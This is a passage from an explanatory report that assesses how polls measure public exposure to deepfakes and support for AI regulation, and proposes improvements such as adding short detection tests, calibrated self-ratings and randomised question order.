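The Swiss survey is commissioned research: the Swiss Foundation for Technology Assessment paid for its data collection. It supports the claim that respondents favoured restricting deepfakes. It also asked how often people encounter deepfakes, but the answers can't show how common deepfakes are in Switzerland because they depend on people recognising them. Despite respondents' support for restrictions, Switzerland rejected specific rules on deepfakes in 2025.

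*Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey meant to inform decisions on regulation, measured exposure with both general questions and questions about specific political deepfakes that had circulated in the UK. The specific questions are a better measure because people who saw a deepfake and believed it can still report having seen it. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the survey's percentages may not hold for the whole country.

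The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland briefs people before it asks them to choose between policies on AI. Its introduction mentions calls for regulation, new capacities and efficiencies, and the concern that AI could cause harm by accident or through misuse. Their answers are evidence of what people want after hearing the arguments, but they can't show what the public thinks now, because most people haven't had the briefing.

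Advocates pick poll questions that suit their cause, but the answers can still be useful. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. This format avoids people's habit of agreeing with whatever a poll proposes. But it also produces a winner when many respondents have no opinion, so the poll is better evidence of which option people prefer than of how firmly they prefer it.

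ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a survey by Blue Rose Research, arguing that it used leading questions and false choices to test messages for Democrats. ITIF is a think tank with its own position, which is that governments should concentrate on helping displaced workers. It accepts that the public's anxieties are real but disputes what the poll can prove about policy.

The figures in public warnings are the weakest evidence. A security notice from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi says that 87% of surveyed companies couldn't tell real creditors from deepfake ones. If the companies reported this themselves, the figure can include only the deceptions they later discovered. The notice also repeats a claim that 71% of images shared on social media are AI-generated or AI-edited. Measuring that share would require a reliable way to identify such images, and because the figure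 includes edited photographs, it is of little use for estimating how many images are fake.

### What a better poll would include

The easiest improvement is to add a short test next to the self-rating. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI labels in social media feeds, asks participants to rate how confident they feel in identifying AI-made images, then shows them three images and asks whether AI generated each one. Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' experiment typically took 6 to 9 seconds per clip, so at that pace ten items would add 60 to 90 seconds to a questionnaire.

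Three images are enough to demonstrate the idea but too few to measure how well the public detects fakes. If detection rates vary across fakes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average for three fakes could easily be 17 points away from the average for all fakes, no matter how many people take part. With 50 fakes, the error falls to about 4 points. A pollster could prepare 50 real and 50 AI-made items and show each respondent ten at random. In a sample of 1,500, about 150 people would judge each item.

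Pollsters should ask people to rate themselves in the same units as the test score, so that the two can be compared: "Out of ten items like these, half of them made by AI, how many would you get right?" Stating the share made by AI gives everyone the same task to imagine and tells readers what the score refers to. Results should include the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as well as accuracy. A pollster could also show a random group only two fakes in ten, to find out whether people's error rates stay the same when fakes are rarer.

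Most respondents should also answer the policy questions before taking the test, because Yan and colleagues' participants favoured stricter rules after the task. Pollsters could randomly assign the rest to answer after the test, either with or without seeing their scores first. Comparing the groups would show whether any change in views on regulation comes from learning the score or from being reminded that fakes exist.

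Poll questions about experience should name known fakes, as the British survey did, and include one that never existed, so that researchers can estimate how many people claim to remember something they can't have seen. When someone reports a cloned call or a fake video, a follow-up question should ask how they found out. An answer such as "My daughter told me she hadn't rung" is much better evidence than "it sounded odd".

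Pollsters could test the effect of a "don't know enough to say" option by offering it to a random half of the sample. Pew's February 2026 questionnaire already assigns people at random to one of two forms, so the same method could be used for this test.

All of this depends on publishing the questions, the answer options and, after the interviews, the test items. Pew publishes its questionnaires, including the instructions for programmers. The methodology in Malwarebytes' *Face Value* covers the sample, dates and weighting but not the question wording, so readers can't check whether the 66% in 2025 and the 85% in 2026 answered the same question.
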